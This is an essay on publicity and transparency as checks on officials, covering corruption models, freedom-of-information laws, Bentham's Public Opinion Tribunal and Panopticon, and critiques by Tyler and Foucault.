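# Publicity and transparency as checks on officials

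## Publicity as a check on power

In political thought, publicity means that the people affected by official acts know, or could find out, about those acts and the rules and reasons behind them. Liberal writers since the eighteenth century have counted it among the main restraints on public power, along with elections and independent courts. They reason that officials behave better when others can see what they do. Most of the debate is about how, and how often, this visibility improves their behaviour.

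To enforce its rules, a society must give police officers, tax inspectors, judges, prison guards and other officials powers that it denies to everyone else, such as the power to search houses, impose fines or lock people up. These officials also want money, promotion and easy shifts, and they have friends to help and grudges to settle. A power to fine shopkeepers, for example, can serve all of these interests. Voters, superiors and courts could punish the abuse, but they rarely see it happen. A shopkeeper who paid an official to escape a fair fine has every reason to keep quiet, and one who paid to escape an unfair fine may have no proof. Appointing a second official to watch the first helps only as far as someone watches the second. Publicity offers a way out of this regress because it lets the general public do the watching, and they have no official powers to sell.

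### Publicity, transparency, secrecy and privacy

Transparency is the practice of making official information available, whether or not anyone reads it. The political scientists Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, distinguish it from publicity, which exists only once a broader audience has received the information and understood it. Philosophers mostly use "publicity" more loosely, to include acts that anyone could observe if they looked. A city that posts 40,000 pages of police stop records online is transparent from the day it posts them. If nobody opens the files, there is publicity in the loose sense but not in Lindstedt and Naurin's.

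The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) takes from the philosopher David Luban a scale of publicity that runs from general knowledge (each person knows, or could know), through mutual knowledge (each also knows that the others know), to open critical debate. Mutual knowledge can matter a good deal in practice. Suppose every household in a village knows that the constable takes bribes, but each believes that it alone has noticed. Nobody wants to be the first to complain, so the constable is safe until someone raises the matter at a meeting.

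Publicity has two opposites, secrecy and privacy. Secrecy is the deliberate concealment of information, while privacy is the protection of a person's own life from other people's view. An unpublished order to stop every driver from one district is secret, and a police officer's medical history is private. Secret and private information are often filed together. A misconduct file, for example, may hold both the officer's home address and an account of what he did to a prisoner, so a reasonable disclosure rule has to separate them. Much official conduct is neither private nor secret but remains unknown because nobody wrote it down.

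### Two claims for publicity

People who praise publicity often conflate two claims that need different support. The causal claim is that exposure changes how officials behave because it brings punishment, such as prison, dismissal or a ruined reputation. Evidence from actual governments can count for or against this. The moral claim is that a policy is suspect if its makers could not disclose it. An official could apply this test privately, even if nobody would ever find out, by asking whether he could announce what he was about to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a contrast between actual publicity, where disclosure happens, and hypothetical publicity, where the question is only whether it could.

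Either claim can be false while the other is true. A military government may publish a decree that lets its soldiers seize farms, and then seize them because nobody can stop it. Disclosure has not restrained the government, but this does not refute the moral claim, which concerns policies that have to be kept secret. Similarly, a tax office might find that publishing its inspectors' decisions cuts bribery by half, but this would not show whether its secret list of firms to audit next month is unjust.

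### From disclosure to punishment

The causal claim has a mechanism, and Lindstedt and Naurin write it as an inequality. A rational official takes a bribe if

B > p × C

where B is the benefit he sees in the corrupt act, p is the chance that he will have to answer for it, and C is what answering for it would cost him. Publicity works on p. But between the act and the punishment lie at least five steps, and each can fail:

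1. The act, or a record of it, is open to outsiders.
2. Someone notices it.
3. That person understands what the record means.
4. They disapprove.
5. They, or others whom they can move, are able to punish the official.

Suppose a restaurant owner offers an inspector 1,000 dollars to overlook rats in the kitchen. If she accepts, she will lose 2,000 dollars in fines and wages, but only if every step in a chain of five happens. The steps include the city publishing her report, a reporter or neighbour reading it, and that reader realising that a clean report does not fit a kitchen with rats. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Her expected loss is then roughly 655 dollars, which is less than the bribe.

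If a reformer makes disclosure perfect, so that the first link always holds, the chance of punishment rises to 0.41 and the expected loss to 819 dollars, which is still less than the bribe is worth. If the reformer perfects a second link as well, the expected loss rises to 1,024 dollars, slightly more than the value of the bribe. But if any one link never holds, for example because no one has the power to dismiss an inspector, the chance of punishment is zero even if the other four are perfect.

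The figures are made up, and the model leaves things out. Thousands of people may have access to the same report, and only one of them needs to notice, so the second link can be much stronger than it would be with a single reader. The inspector also acts on her own guess about the odds, which a single well-known scandal may push far above the truth. Even with these corrections, the strengths of the links still multiply together, so improving a strong link does little while another remains weak.

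Kosack and Fung (2014) divide the process differently. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, their review of research on public services, uses a four-step "action cycle": people find the information relevant, they act on it, their action matters to the service provider, and the provider responds by improving the service instead of resisting or manipulating the figures. They argue that a programme fails if any step fails, and they mention another group's version with ten steps. Dividing the process into more steps does not necessarily make it more likely to fail, since each smaller step is more likely to succeed. Such lists are useful for identifying which step fails.

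Two of Kosack and Fung's cases show this. In Uganda in 2004, researchers gave randomly chosen communities score cards that compared their local clinic with others and with government standards. Residents and clinic staff then met to agree on a plan. The researchers supplied no extra nurses or medicine, yet a year later deaths of children under five were 33% lower than in the comparison communities, and use of general outpatient services was up by 20%. In a village in Uttar Pradesh, India, in 2006, the charity Pratham tested schoolchildren and presented the dismal results at a public meeting. A parent whose son had learned nothing in five years of school told the headmaster that he had betrayed them. The headmaster replied that the parents were donkeys and so were their children. The meeting had disclosure, attention, understanding and disapproval, but the headmaster plainly expected no consequences.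 Fox (2007) makes the point more generally in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, writing that transparency mobilises shame, and the shameless may not be vulnerable to exposure.

The Ugandan result is striking, but it comes from one experiment, and Kosack and Fung describe the wider record as mixed, with successes, failures and even backlashes. Lindstedt and Naurin looked for the same pattern across 107 countries. They used press freedom as the measure of transparency, free and fair elections as voters' means of punishing officials, and education as an indicator of how well people could understand the information. A freer press was associated with much less corruption where elections were fair and education was high, but the effect was minimal and statistically insignificant where both were weak.

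Lindstedt and Naurin also reworked an earlier calculation by the economists Brunetti and Weder, who estimated that Norwegian press freedom would bring corruption in Nigeria down to the level of Belgium, 26th in the international ranking. After allowing for the quality of Nigeria's elections, Lindstedt and Naurin predicted a smaller improvement, to the level of Albania in 81st place, and could not say with confidence that Nigeria would move from 108th at all. Their study is decent evidence that the links depend on each other, but its specific figures are weakly supported because the corruption scores rest on people's perceptions and a comparison between countries cannot show what would happen inside one of them.

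### Open records, open courts and open debates

Governments have mostly worked on the first link. Sweden led with its Freedom of the Press Act of 1766, which gave the public access to official records. The principle remains part of Swedish fundamental law, but it has limits. Boards and working committees, for example, usually deliberate in private.

Some writers trace open courts in English law to before Magna Carta in 1215. In *Scott v Scott* (1913), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated public access as a matter of principle, not convenience. In countries that follow this tradition, a hearing is open unless there is good reason to close it. Canadian judges have accepted the privacy of minors, personal dignity and some terrorism cases as reasons. An open court does more than an open archive because spectators can hear the evidence and argument in order, and a party who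 thinks the judge erred can often appeal.

Parliaments accepted publicity later. The British House of Commons long treated printed reports of its debates as a breach of its privileges, and largely stopped enforcing the ban after a failed attempt to punish several London printers in 1771. Published debates help with the third link, understanding, in a way that raw documents may not. *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU* (Naurin, 2017) examines a body that publishes documents but lacks such debates. The Council, in which ministers of the member states negotiate European laws, has released thousands of papers and broadcasts some of its deliberations live, yet scholars still rank it among the most secretive legislatures in the world. Naurin argues that this is because the ministers go home once they have a deal, so no majority has to defend the result in public against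 a minority that attacks it. As a result, people outside a small circle of experts never learn what the choice was about.

Freedom-of-information laws, which let people request records and require the government to supply them or explain its refusal, spread slowly at first and then very quickly. The United States Congress passed its act in 1966. By Kosack and Fung's count, only 14 countries had national laws of this kind by 1990, but some 94 had them in force by March 2013. The United Nations' *International Day for Universal Access to Information* reports that 141 countries and territories had a legal guarantee of access in 2025. This count is broader than Kosack and Fung's because the international indicator, as the World Bank describes it, includes constitutional and policy guarantees as well as statutes. According to *Celebrating International Universal Access to Information Day 2025*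 (2025), by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption groups, Austria's act of January 2024 means that every country in Europe has now passed such a law. A treaty with a general right of access, the Tromsø Convention, came into force in 2020, though only 17 countries had ratified it when the Coalition wrote.

An access-to-information law does not guarantee an answer. For the Centre for Law and Democracy's *Global Comparative Testing of Responses to Requests for Information* (2025), volunteers sent public authorities the same two questions, one about purchases of Covid-19 vaccines and one about the costliest environmental incidents, without saying it was a test. The results cover 146 requests in 76 countries. Authorities fully disclosed the information in 42% of cases, a figure that slightly overstates disclosure because it includes replies that the authority held no such information.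 They explicitly refused 2% of requests and gave no substantive reply to 38%, leaving those applicants with no stated reason to contest. Some governments may be unable to answer. Walmsley notes in *The integrity dividend* that 51 countries in the 2025 survey by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, reported having record-keeping systems but could not supply data on their record-keeping.

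Governments can also withdraw public access to information. Germany's federal access law has been in force since 2006. According to Ballweber (2026), in *Weltweit gefordert, in Deutschland unter Druck*, the ministries never came to like it; a coalition promised the law in 1998, but officials had reservations, and members of parliament eventually introduced it themselves. The present government plans to restrict the law considerably. Human Rights Watch's *Germany* (2026) calls on ministers to abandon the amendments, which some critics say would effectively abolish the law.

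### Who defends what

The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham is the leading defender of the causal claim, and he pictured the whole public sitting as a court over its officials. Immanuel Kant gave the moral claim its best-known form, a test of whether a policy could survive disclosure. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, opposed both views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that secrecy may sometimes make right an act that would be wrong if done openly. Many later writers take a position in between, accepting particular secrets as long as the public has openly debated which kinds to allow. They disagree about whether to guard against abuse of those secrets through overseers with clearance to see them, insiders who leak, or technical methods that prove one fact about a hidden record and reveal nothing else. Other disputes concern the public itself. Sceptics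 doubt that many people look at what officials disclose, that those who look will object when the victims are unpopular, or that they can follow a decision made by a computer. The last doubt grows if AI systems come to enforce rules through more actions than any number of people could read.

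## Bentham's tribunal of public opinion

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) trained as a lawyer but spent his career designing laws and institutions, mostly without a request from any government. He judged them by a single standard, the greatest happiness of the greatest number. For many years he assumed that rulers would adopt a better arrangement once someone showed it to them. Tyler, in *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy*, attributes Bentham's loss of this belief to the British government's continuing failure to adopt his plan for a model prison, after which he thought the government irredeemably corrupt. Schofield (2006), in *Utility and Democracy*, dates the change to about 1804, when the idea of "sinister interest" emerged in Bentham's thought.

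### Sinister interest and the moral sanction

A sinister interest is an interest of officials or their allies that conflicts with the interest of the whole community. For example, a judge who collects a fee at every stage of a lawsuit wants a larger income, as most people do, but he gets it by making other people's lawsuits longer. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Jeremy Bentham*, Bentham called the lawyers' interest hostile to that of everyone who has a case in court or may one day need one.

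Bentham's argument for watching officials starts from the claim that people usually put their own interest ahead of other people's. Officials do the same, and their office gives them unusual means of doing it. If nobody stops them, they will give up the public's interest for their own, which he called the "sinister sacrifice". Their colleagues and superiors often share the gains, so the people who bear the losses have to stop them, and those people can punish only what they know about. A few selfless ministers would not refute the claim about self-interest, because Bentham offered it mainly as the safest assumption on which to design a government, as Zhai and Schofield (2022) point out in *Democracy*.

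The public can punish an official without a court. Bentham used "sanction" for any source of pain or pleasure that gives people a reason to act one way rather than another. The law supplies one kind, through fines and prison. The moral sanction, which he also called the popular sanction, is the loss of reputation and goodwill that people suffer when others disapprove of them. It hurts because everyone depends on favours that no law requires. If a town despises its tax collector, tradesmen refuse him credit and nobody speaks up for him when he wants promotion. In Lindstedt and Naurin's inequality for an official weighing a bribe, the moral sanction adds to C, the cost of answering for the act, even if the official's friends control every court.

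This sanction can range from a cold look in the street to the fall of a government, since in Bentham's view a ruler's power consists of other people's obedience. *Bentham's Concept of Security in a Global Context* (Kaino, 2009) quotes his list of the forms it can take, which includes insulting songs, posters, and obstruction of tax collectors and of the courts' judgments. The last resort is for people to stop obeying altogether. Mutual knowledge matters most for the stronger forms, because 10,000 villagers who refuse together to pay an unjust tax are much harder to punish than one who refuses alone.

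### Who sits on the tribunal

Bentham pictured the people who apply the moral sanction as a court, which he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. He admitted that it was a fiction, though a useful one. It has no premises, no fixed membership and no rules of its own. He began to treat the public this way in *Political Tactics*, which he wrote in 1788–9 with the coming meeting of the French Estates-General in mind. He developed the idea in *Securities against Misrule* (1822) and made it part of the design of a state in *Constitutional Code*, whose first volume appeared in 1830.

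In *Securities against Misrule* the tribunal can be no larger than the country's adult population. The *Code* widens it, by Tyler's account, to include anyone in the world, man or woman, citizen or foreigner, who takes an interest in what the state's officials are doing. People join by listening to a trial or a debate, speaking at a public meeting, writing to a newspaper or even attending a play with a political subject.

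Most members of the public will not study the evidence, so Bentham divided the tribunal into a committee, who look into a particular case themselves, and a wider body, who adopt the committee's opinion. For example, 10,000 people may come to despise the governor of a workhouse when only ten have read its accounts. The division saves a great deal of labour, but it means that most members of the tribunal condemn or acquit on someone else's word.

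In the *Code*, Bentham gives the tribunal four functions. Its members gather and pass on evidence about official conduct (the statistic function), judge that conduct (the censorial function), carry out the judgment by giving or withholding goodwill (the executive function), and propose improvements (the melioration-suggestive function).

The electorate is smaller than the tribunal but has stronger powers. In the *Code* it consists of men over 21 who can read and are not merely visiting the country. They can appoint and remove officials, and can order the trial of an official they have removed for misconduct. Bentham had argued elsewhere for giving women the vote, but he did not include women's suffrage in the *Code*. A woman, an illiterate labourer or a visiting Portuguese sailor could judge a minister but not dismiss him. Their judgment counts partly because voters hear it, and partly because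 the minister must live among people who share it. The tribunal also works between elections, although Bentham wanted elections every year.

According to Tyler, the constitution was to support the tribunal by forbidding the government to ban or tax political discussion and by legally requiring officials to produce the information the public needed. Bentham kept a law of defamation, but only for statements that were lies or made recklessly. He also accepted limits on speech where national security was at stake, with an independent check that the government was not using security as a pretext to suppress criticism.

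### The newspaper as a court

Newspapers connect the scattered members of this tribunal. Bentham thought that in a representative democracy only the chief minister did more important work than the editor of the leading popular paper. The minister sets legal punishment in motion, and the editor does the same for the moral sanction.

Bentham's comparison between a newspaper and a court is close enough to follow through a single case. Suppose a customs officer locks up a merchant's cargo until the merchant pays him. The merchant writes to the paper, and his letter is the accusation. The officer, or a friend of his, replies that the cargo's papers were out of order, which is the defence. Other merchants then send in receipts and describe how the officer treated them, while a clerk at the customs house confirms or denies that the papers were faulty. Zhai and Schofield stress this stage. Bentham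 listed receiving, collecting and storing evidence, and hearing both sides' arguments, among the tribunal's basic operations, and he did not regard a burst of popular anger as a substitute. Each reader then reaches a verdict. Execution of the verdict follows when merchants shun the officer, his superiors find him an embarrassment, and voters turn against the minister who protects him.

A newspaper also lacks some of a court's powers. A court can force a witness to attend, but an editor can only print that the officer declined to answer and let readers draw the natural conclusion. Nobody counts the readers' verdicts, so nobody can say exactly what the tribunal decided. No rule sets the punishment either, so an officer who took one small bribe may lose all his friends while a well-connected thief keeps his. A newspaper's one advantage is that it can reopen a case whenever new evidence arrives.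 But the procedure depends on the editor printing the merchant's letter. An editor who is friends with the head of customs has a sinister interest too, and Bentham's main protection against it was the freedom of other people to start newspapers.

Bentham also wanted members of the public to take part in court cases. Ben-Dor (2007), in *The institutionalisation of public opinion*, examines his plan for a "quasi-jury", so called because it keeps some features of the traditional jury. Quasi-jurors would hear the case, ask questions and give their opinion of the judge's proposed decision, but the judge would still decide. An ordinary jury shares responsibility for the result, so a bad judge can shift blame onto it. A judge who overrules a quasi-jury is solely responsible for the decision and makes it in front of people who have heard all the evidence. Ben-Dor writes that the scheme was meant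 to intensify and focus the public's gaze. It also addresses a weakness of newspapers, because quasi-jurors have to hear the whole case, including the dull parts.

### A charter for Tripoli

Bentham worked out on paper how his theory could apply in a country without elections. In 1822 he met Hassuna D'Ghies, a diplomat from a leading family of Tripoli, which is now part of Libya. Its ruler, the Pasha, had come to power through a civil war with his brother and could take any subject's life, liberty or property. Bentham drafted a constitutional charter for the Pasha to grant. According to Kaino, one part protected the nation as a whole, mainly by securing religious freedom and the right to appeal to public opinion. The other part protected individuals against secret imprisonment, banishment, secret killing, the misuse of their private papers and oppression by officials. If an official broke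 the charter, the news was to spread and the people would apply the moral sanction.

Bentham admitted that newspapers could not easily do this work in Tripoli, so he planned to use institutions that already reached everybody. The country had about 3,000 mosques, which together had authority over all its territory, and a judge in each of its nine districts.

The obvious difficulty is that the Pasha would have to agree. Bentham conceded that asking a despot for protection against himself looks as absurd as defending a man from an armed attacker by giving the attacker more weapons. But Bentham argued that the Pasha gained nothing from much of the extortion that his subordinates and the rich practised, so he might not mind a check on them. He might also fail to see how mere publicity could restrain him. The Pasha also stood to profit, because his revenue came largely from a tax on crops and nobody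 would invest in land that an official could seize next year. Bentham also suggested that an assembly chosen by the people should approve the Pasha's heir in advance, to prevent another war of succession.

The argument about revenue works best on a ruler who expects to be in power when the harvests improve, because one who fears he will soon be overthrown has reason to take what he can now. The Pasha never granted the charter. *Preparations for Civil War in Tripoli in the 1820s* (Hume, 1980) reports that opposition to him had been building for over twenty years before his family's rule collapsed in 1835. Bentham came to think that only a representative democracy would reliably protect publicity, because the public could remove rulers who tried to abolish it.

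### Open assemblies and permitted secrets

*Political Tactics* gives several reasons why a legislature should debate in public. Members do their duty better when the public can see whether they neglect it. Voters can choose between candidates on their records, and people accept a law more readily when they have heard the case for it. Publicity also brings legislators information they lack. A legislator who proposes a tax on salt, for example, may learn from a fisherman's letter that it would ruin the fish-curing trade.

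Bentham allowed exceptions to publicity. An assembly could meet in private where publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people needlessly or punish the guilty too severely. He also supported the secret ballot. A voter holds no office that he could abuse, and a tenant who votes while his landlord watches is likely to vote as the landlord wishes.

For the courts he was more detailed. Tyler counts nine grounds on which a judge might restrict publicity:

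- people might disrupt the hearing;
- a witness might want to use it to make malicious statements;
- disclosure might destroy a source of information, for example by endangering an informant's life;
- it might unjustifiably damage someone's economic interests;
- it might violate legitimate privacy;
- it might, in Bentham's view, corrupt women and children;
- it might reveal state secrets;
- publishing the evidence might cost more than it was worth;
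- publishing documents and transcripts might swell the record too far.

A lazy or corrupt judge could use the nine exceptions to close almost any hearing, so Bentham added safeguards. The presumption was always for openness. Cases of popular sedition, civil disobedience and the defamation of politicians had to stay open, although these are the ones a government would most like to close. Bentham required a record of anything heard in private, so that a later inquiry could find a miscarriage of justice. He also barred judges from hearing only secret cases, because he thought a judge who usually sat in public would keep the habit of self-restraint in private.

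The privacy exception reflects a concern that public opinion can harm people. *Political Tactics* and the *Code* deal mostly with exposing the powerful, but *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* discusses Bentham's design for the Sotimion, a residence for unmarried pregnant women. Concealment there was meant to protect the women from the harm publicity would cause them.

### Delusion

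Everything so far depends on the public judging the facts sensibly once it has them. Bentham knew that rulers worked hard to prevent this. He held that bad governments survive through corruption and delusion, and he compiled a book of political fallacies, which he defined as arguments that people use to deceive or that are likely to deceive.

Bentham divided the tribunal into a democratic section, made up of the many who live under government, and an aristocratic section, made up of the rulers, the rich and the influential. When a minister gives his nephew a salary for doing nothing, the aristocratic section may consider it proper provision for a gentleman, since its members hope for the same. The majority pays for the salary and has no such hope. Bentham therefore trusted the majority's interest, but he trusted its opinions less because the many often took them from the few.

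Bentham gave four sources of false belief. For example, high court fees might do nothing for justice, yet most of a town believes they are essential to it. One judge knows the fees are not essential but says they are to protect his income, which is sinister interest. A second judge sincerely believes they are essential because the belief suits him, which Bentham called interest-begotten prejudice. A shopkeeper believes it because judges do, and judges are learned men, which is authority-begotten prejudice. His neighbour tries to follow the accounts but cannot, which Bentham put down to intellectual weakness.

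Disclosure does not help equally with all four. Publishing the court's receipts may expose a judge who lies, but it may have no effect on a shopkeeper who will ask a judge what they mean. Bentham answered that such errors would fade with practice. In *Political Tactics*, he argued that the public's poor judgment was a reason to tell it more, since people judge badly when others withhold the facts. He thought the tribunal could make mistakes, but that it was too large to bribe and was always learning.

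Tyler finds this naive. He argues that Bentham believed rational inquiry would lead all citizens to the same conclusions, and never found a sound way of telling harmful fictions from useful ones. Only specialists would have had the time and skill to apply his method of exposing misleading language, which would have given them considerable power over everyone else's judgment. Tyler also takes up the philosopher Herbert Marcuse's objection to John Stuart Mill that a society can permit free discussion and still leave its elites safe, if its ordinary assumptions are so strong that hardly anyone takes radical criticism seriously. Tyler concludes that Bentham's method could not free the public from such assumptions. Still, he thinks that those who reject Marcuse's own remedy, which included the violent suppression of right-wing views, are left with something like Bentham's constitution.

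Schofield identifies a related problem with the order of reform. Bentham thought that only a representative democracy would open government fully to the public, and that only pressure from an enlightened public would create one. Until then, the existing government had strong reasons to keep people ignorant. The problem is serious but not insurmountable, because a little publicity, such as one newspaper that the censor overlooks, can lead to more.

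Zhai and Schofield suggest that Bentham would discount opinions that social media had manipulated, or perhaps not count them at all. This would protect the tribunal's reputation, but somebody would have to decide which opinions were too deluded to count, and that person could gain a lot by abusing the power. The public would then need to watch him, but he could disqualify the opinions of anyone who did.

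Bentham's own writings contain a case that is hard to reconcile with his optimism. England in his day hanged men for homosexual acts. He argued over several decades that consensual acts of this kind did no harm and that punishing them was "pure evil", and he counted infamy, which is the moral sanction itself, among the wrongs these men suffered. Most of the tribunal would have disagreed with him, and he left the work unpublished. His exception for private life would have shielded some of the victims. But the public's view did not come from a lack of information about officials, and more open courts would not have changed it. The error did eventually fade in England, and Parliament legalised such acts in private between men over 21 in 1967, but this was 135 years after Bentham's death and too late to help the men he had written about.

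Another complaint is that constant watching damages relations between citizens and government. Bentham accepted that publicity was a system of distrust, and asked whom people should distrust if not those with great power and great temptations to misuse it. Bruno (2017), in *Vigilance and Confidence*, argues that this is only half of his view. Bruno separates the standpoint of someone designing institutions from that of the public overseeing them, and finds that Bentham recommended a sober distrust of authorities in general together with trust in the particular officials and institutions that prove worthy of it. The general distrust makes the particular trust possible. When a treasurer's books are closed, citizens can't tell an honest treasurer from a thief, so it is sensible to be wary of both. Opening the books lets the honest treasurer earn a reputation that the thief cannot, provided that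 readers can tell good accounts from bad.

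## Bentham's open offices and public registers

Bentham thought the public's ability to watch an official depended largely on the building where the official worked. Even if the law opens a court to everyone, few people can follow a case in a tiny room. He complained that the Court of King's Bench in Westminster Hall was open only in name, because hardly anyone could get in to hear. He therefore designed buildings himself, beginning with a prison.

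### The inspection principle

Bentham called his prison design the Panopticon, from the Greek for seeing everything. His brother Samuel had devised the building to supervise workers in Russia, and Bentham described it in letters home in 1787. *Panopticon* recommends it for factories, schools, hospitals and madhouses as well as prisons, since in all of them a few people must watch many. Ideally, an inspector would watch every inmate at every moment. Since this is impossible, the inspection principle is to make inmates believe at every moment that they are being watched, with no means of finding out otherwise, so that they behave as if the inspector never looked away.

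The building is a ring of cells around a central lodge. Each cell has a large window in the outer wall and a light iron grating on the inner side, so the inspector sees the prisoner against the daylight. Blinds cover the lodge's windows. Bentham also divided the lodge into quarters with partitions and staggered the openings between them, so that light could not pass straight through and show whether anyone was inside. At night, lamps with reflectors would light the cells. A tin tube would run from the lodge to each cell, so that the inspector could speak to one prisoner without the others learning that he was busy.

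Bentham's example prison is 100 feet across, with 48 cells on each of two floors. An inspector who looked into the 96 cells one at a time, for equal periods, would watch each prisoner for 15 minutes a day. If the prisoners could see him, each would know he was unwatched for the other 23¾ hours. The blinds prevent prisoners from knowing this, but a prisoner who knew the odds would still put his chance of being watched at any given moment at one in 96. To deter an offence that takes only a moment, the punishment would have to be 96 times as great as his gain from the offence.

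An inspector who could see many cells at a glance would be more likely to notice what any one prisoner did. Bentham also wanted prisoners to overestimate this likelihood. Tusseau (2004) notes in *Sur le panoptisme de Jeremy Bentham* that Bentham aimed to make them certain the inspector knew whatever they did, even when he did not. An inspector could encourage this belief by watching one man for a whole day and then reading him a list of everything he had done.

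### Watching the keepers

An inspector whom nobody can see can easily be cruel or idle. Bentham also wanted a private contractor to run the prison and profit from the prisoners' labour, which would give the contractor a motive to overwork them. In his preface, he promises a new way of obtaining "power of mind over mind" that anyone who wished could secure against abuse.

The security was more watching. Magistrates would inspect the prison, as they were already supposed to inspect others. In an ordinary prison this meant entering every cell and risking jail fever, so they had good reason to stay away. In the Panopticon they could see everyone from the lodge. Any member of the public could visit too, whether to check on a brother's treatment or out of plain curiosity. The historian Janet Semple, whom Schofield quotes, identifies five directions of watching:

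1. The authorities watch the prisoners.
2. The governor watches his subordinates.
3. The subordinates watch the governor.
4. The prisoners spy on each other.
5. The public watches the whole establishment.

Tusseau points out that the prisoners cannot see the inspector. If a guard beat a man in his cell and nobody intervened, the man could not tell whether the inspector had approved, looked away or fallen asleep. Bentham partly made up for this by proposing that the contractor earn a bonus for lives preserved and pay a fine when a former prisoner reoffended. The contractor also had to publish his accounts and methods.

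### The minister's office

The prison scheme finally failed in 1811, but Bentham reused its features in the *Constitutional Code*, where the official sits in the middle and the public looks in from the edge. Zhai and Schofield call this reversal of the prison a "constitutional panopticon".

Schofield describes the minister's office as a many-sided room with a table at the centre for the minister and his clerks. Around it are waiting-boxes, like the boxes in a theatre, for people who have business with him. Most of the boxes are public, and their occupants can see and hear him deal with everyone ahead of them. If a sailor's widow asks why her pension has stopped, and the minister snaps at her or tells her for the third time to come back next month, a dozen strangers hear it, some of whom may have pensions themselves. Schofield suspects that Bentham was drawing on his own experience of officials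 while he promoted the prison, including his attempt in 1799 to get an audience with a secretary to the Treasury.

A partition screens the remaining boxes so that people in the public ones cannot see or overhear their occupants. Bentham's example of a proper use is reporting a crime. If the informer named the culprit in public, the culprit might hear of it and flee to escape arrest. Bentham planned something similar for courts, where the judge could take a witness into a private room behind the bench for a minute and return without clearing the court. The spectators would not hear what the witness said, but they would see who went in and how long they stayed.

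Bentham planned to arrange the thirteen ministries in a crescent or circle, with the prime minister's office at the centre. He wanted the Ministry of Legislation to be permanently open to visitors, with its archives at hand, as a kind of school of government (Van de Maele 2019, *From Bentham to Guadet*). He expected visitors to criticise what they found. In his words, "the civil functionary is paid for being spoken and written at", much as a soldier is paid for being shot at.

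In *Political Tactics*, Bentham plans a legislature whose members sit in rising, nearly circular rows, with a gallery for the public and a separate box for newspaper reporters. In the British Parliament of his day, someone read out the motion at the start of a debate. Latecomers never heard it, and speakers often misquoted it. Bentham wanted the exact words on a large "table of motions" that everyone could see. If a speaker wandered from the subject, the president could silently point a stick at the relevant phrase. A second table would display the rules of debate.

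The reporters' box was part of a system of checks on the record. The assembly would publish an official account, the newspapers would publish their own, and spectators could compare both with what they had heard. If a clerk left out a minister's embarrassing admission, a newspaper report could expose the omission.

### Registers and complaints

Spectators learn only what happens while they are in the room, so Bentham also required officials to keep records. Each task belonged to one named person, who could not blame a committee if it went wrong. According to Tusseau, the main registers are an "outset book", which inventories staff, buildings, goods and money; a journal of their movements; a service register of the work done; and a register of the amount and cause of each loss.

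Inspectors can check the registers against each other. Suppose an army store begins the year with 1,000 blankets, and the journal shows that 300 went to a barracks. There should be 700 left, but an inspector counts only 600. The register of losses must account for the other 100. If the storekeeper has sold them, he has to invent a cause, such as damp, and the inspector could ask to see the rotten blankets. He could instead write that 400 went to the barracks, but then his journal would not match the barracks' inventory. However, a storekeeper and a barracks clerk who shared the proceeds could make all the books agree.

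Complaints can reveal a fraud that doesn't show in the accounts. For example, a soldier who had slept without a blanket could contradict two sets of perfect accounts. Tyler describes an official complaint-book for citizens' grievances against officials, and a duty on ministers to inspect their departments every year and pursue any complaints of misconduct. But the complaint-book is of little use if the clerk who keeps it is a friend of the storekeeper, or if soldiers who complain get the worst duties. The minister may also prefer not to find a scandal in his own department. If his staff know when he is coming, they can prepare, which is an argument for visiting at random times.

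### What the reversal keeps and loses

The reversed Panopticon, like the original, is meant to control people with little actual punishment. Tusseau quotes Bentham's hope that the people would seldom have to dismiss or punish their agents, while the agents would always have a strong sense that it might happen. The reversed design also keeps some of the original's uncertainty, because a minister cannot tell which of the people in the boxes will write to a newspaper.

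A minister can see whether the boxes are empty, so he knows when he can be rude to a caller without being observed, whereas a prisoner has to guess whether the lodge is occupied. Van de Maele stresses that almost anyone under observation in these offices could look back, which was not true of the prison. This makes the arrangement fairer to the officials but weaker as a deterrent.

Officials can also do business elsewhere. Unlike a prisoner confined to his cell, a minister can agree on a contract over dinner and go through the formalities in front of the boxes the next morning. Bentham's plan made this somewhat easier by giving each minister a private area for rest and about a dozen speaking tubes to his colleagues' offices. Van de Maele interprets the tubes as a way for ministers to monitor each other by ear, but ministers could equally have used them to agree on a story before a member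 of the public reached the front of the queue.

Later designers kept the supervision but exempted senior officials, a change Van de Maele traces through three writers. In 1855 an anonymous critic of Britain's War Office proposed a single room, 110 metres long, in which supervisors could watch nearly 1,000 clerks. The minister would not be supervised. A year later the senior civil servant Charles Trevelyan recommended supervised rooms for mechanical work and separate rooms for intellectual work. By the early twentieth century the French architect Julien Guadet wanted directors to have rooms whose walls had "neither eyes nor ears". Three writers cannot show what most offices were like, and it is unclear whether Bentham influenced the first of them. But their plans show how easily a scheme for watching rulers can become one for watching clerks, since the people who commission government buildings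 are usually near the top.

### The charge of total surveillance

A more serious objection is that Bentham wanted everyone under observation. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the Panopticon famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). In a passage that the website Cartome reproduces, he describes it as a machine for separating seeing from being seen. The prisoner can always see the tower but can never tell whether anyone is watching from it. In an extract in New Learning Online's *Michel Foucault on the Power Dynamics in Modern Institutions*, he accepts that letting the public visit would stop the machine from degenerating into tyranny. But visitors who make sure that a keeper uses his power properly do not reduce that power. Foucault also held that discipline, his name for this kind of power, belonged to no single institution, so it could spread far beyond prisons.

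Tusseau finds the same principles in the *Constitutional Code*. The public knows everything about the government, which in turn knows a great deal about the public. Local registrars record births, deaths, marriages and transfers of property, and other officials gather statistics, because a legislator who wants to maximise happiness has to know how people live. Tusseau reports that some critics have called the *Code* a charter for a totalitarian state, though he does not do so himself, and he calls Foucault's reading truncated. Semple denied that the prison was a model of government.

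The critics can point to a sentence, quoted by Tyler, in which Bentham extends official inspection to every establishment, "howsoever private", on the ground that only a sinister interest could gain from keeping inspectors out. Bentham was thinking of powerful bodies such as businesses and churches, which can also hide abuses. But a charity that sheltered runaway servants would have had honest reasons to refuse inspection.

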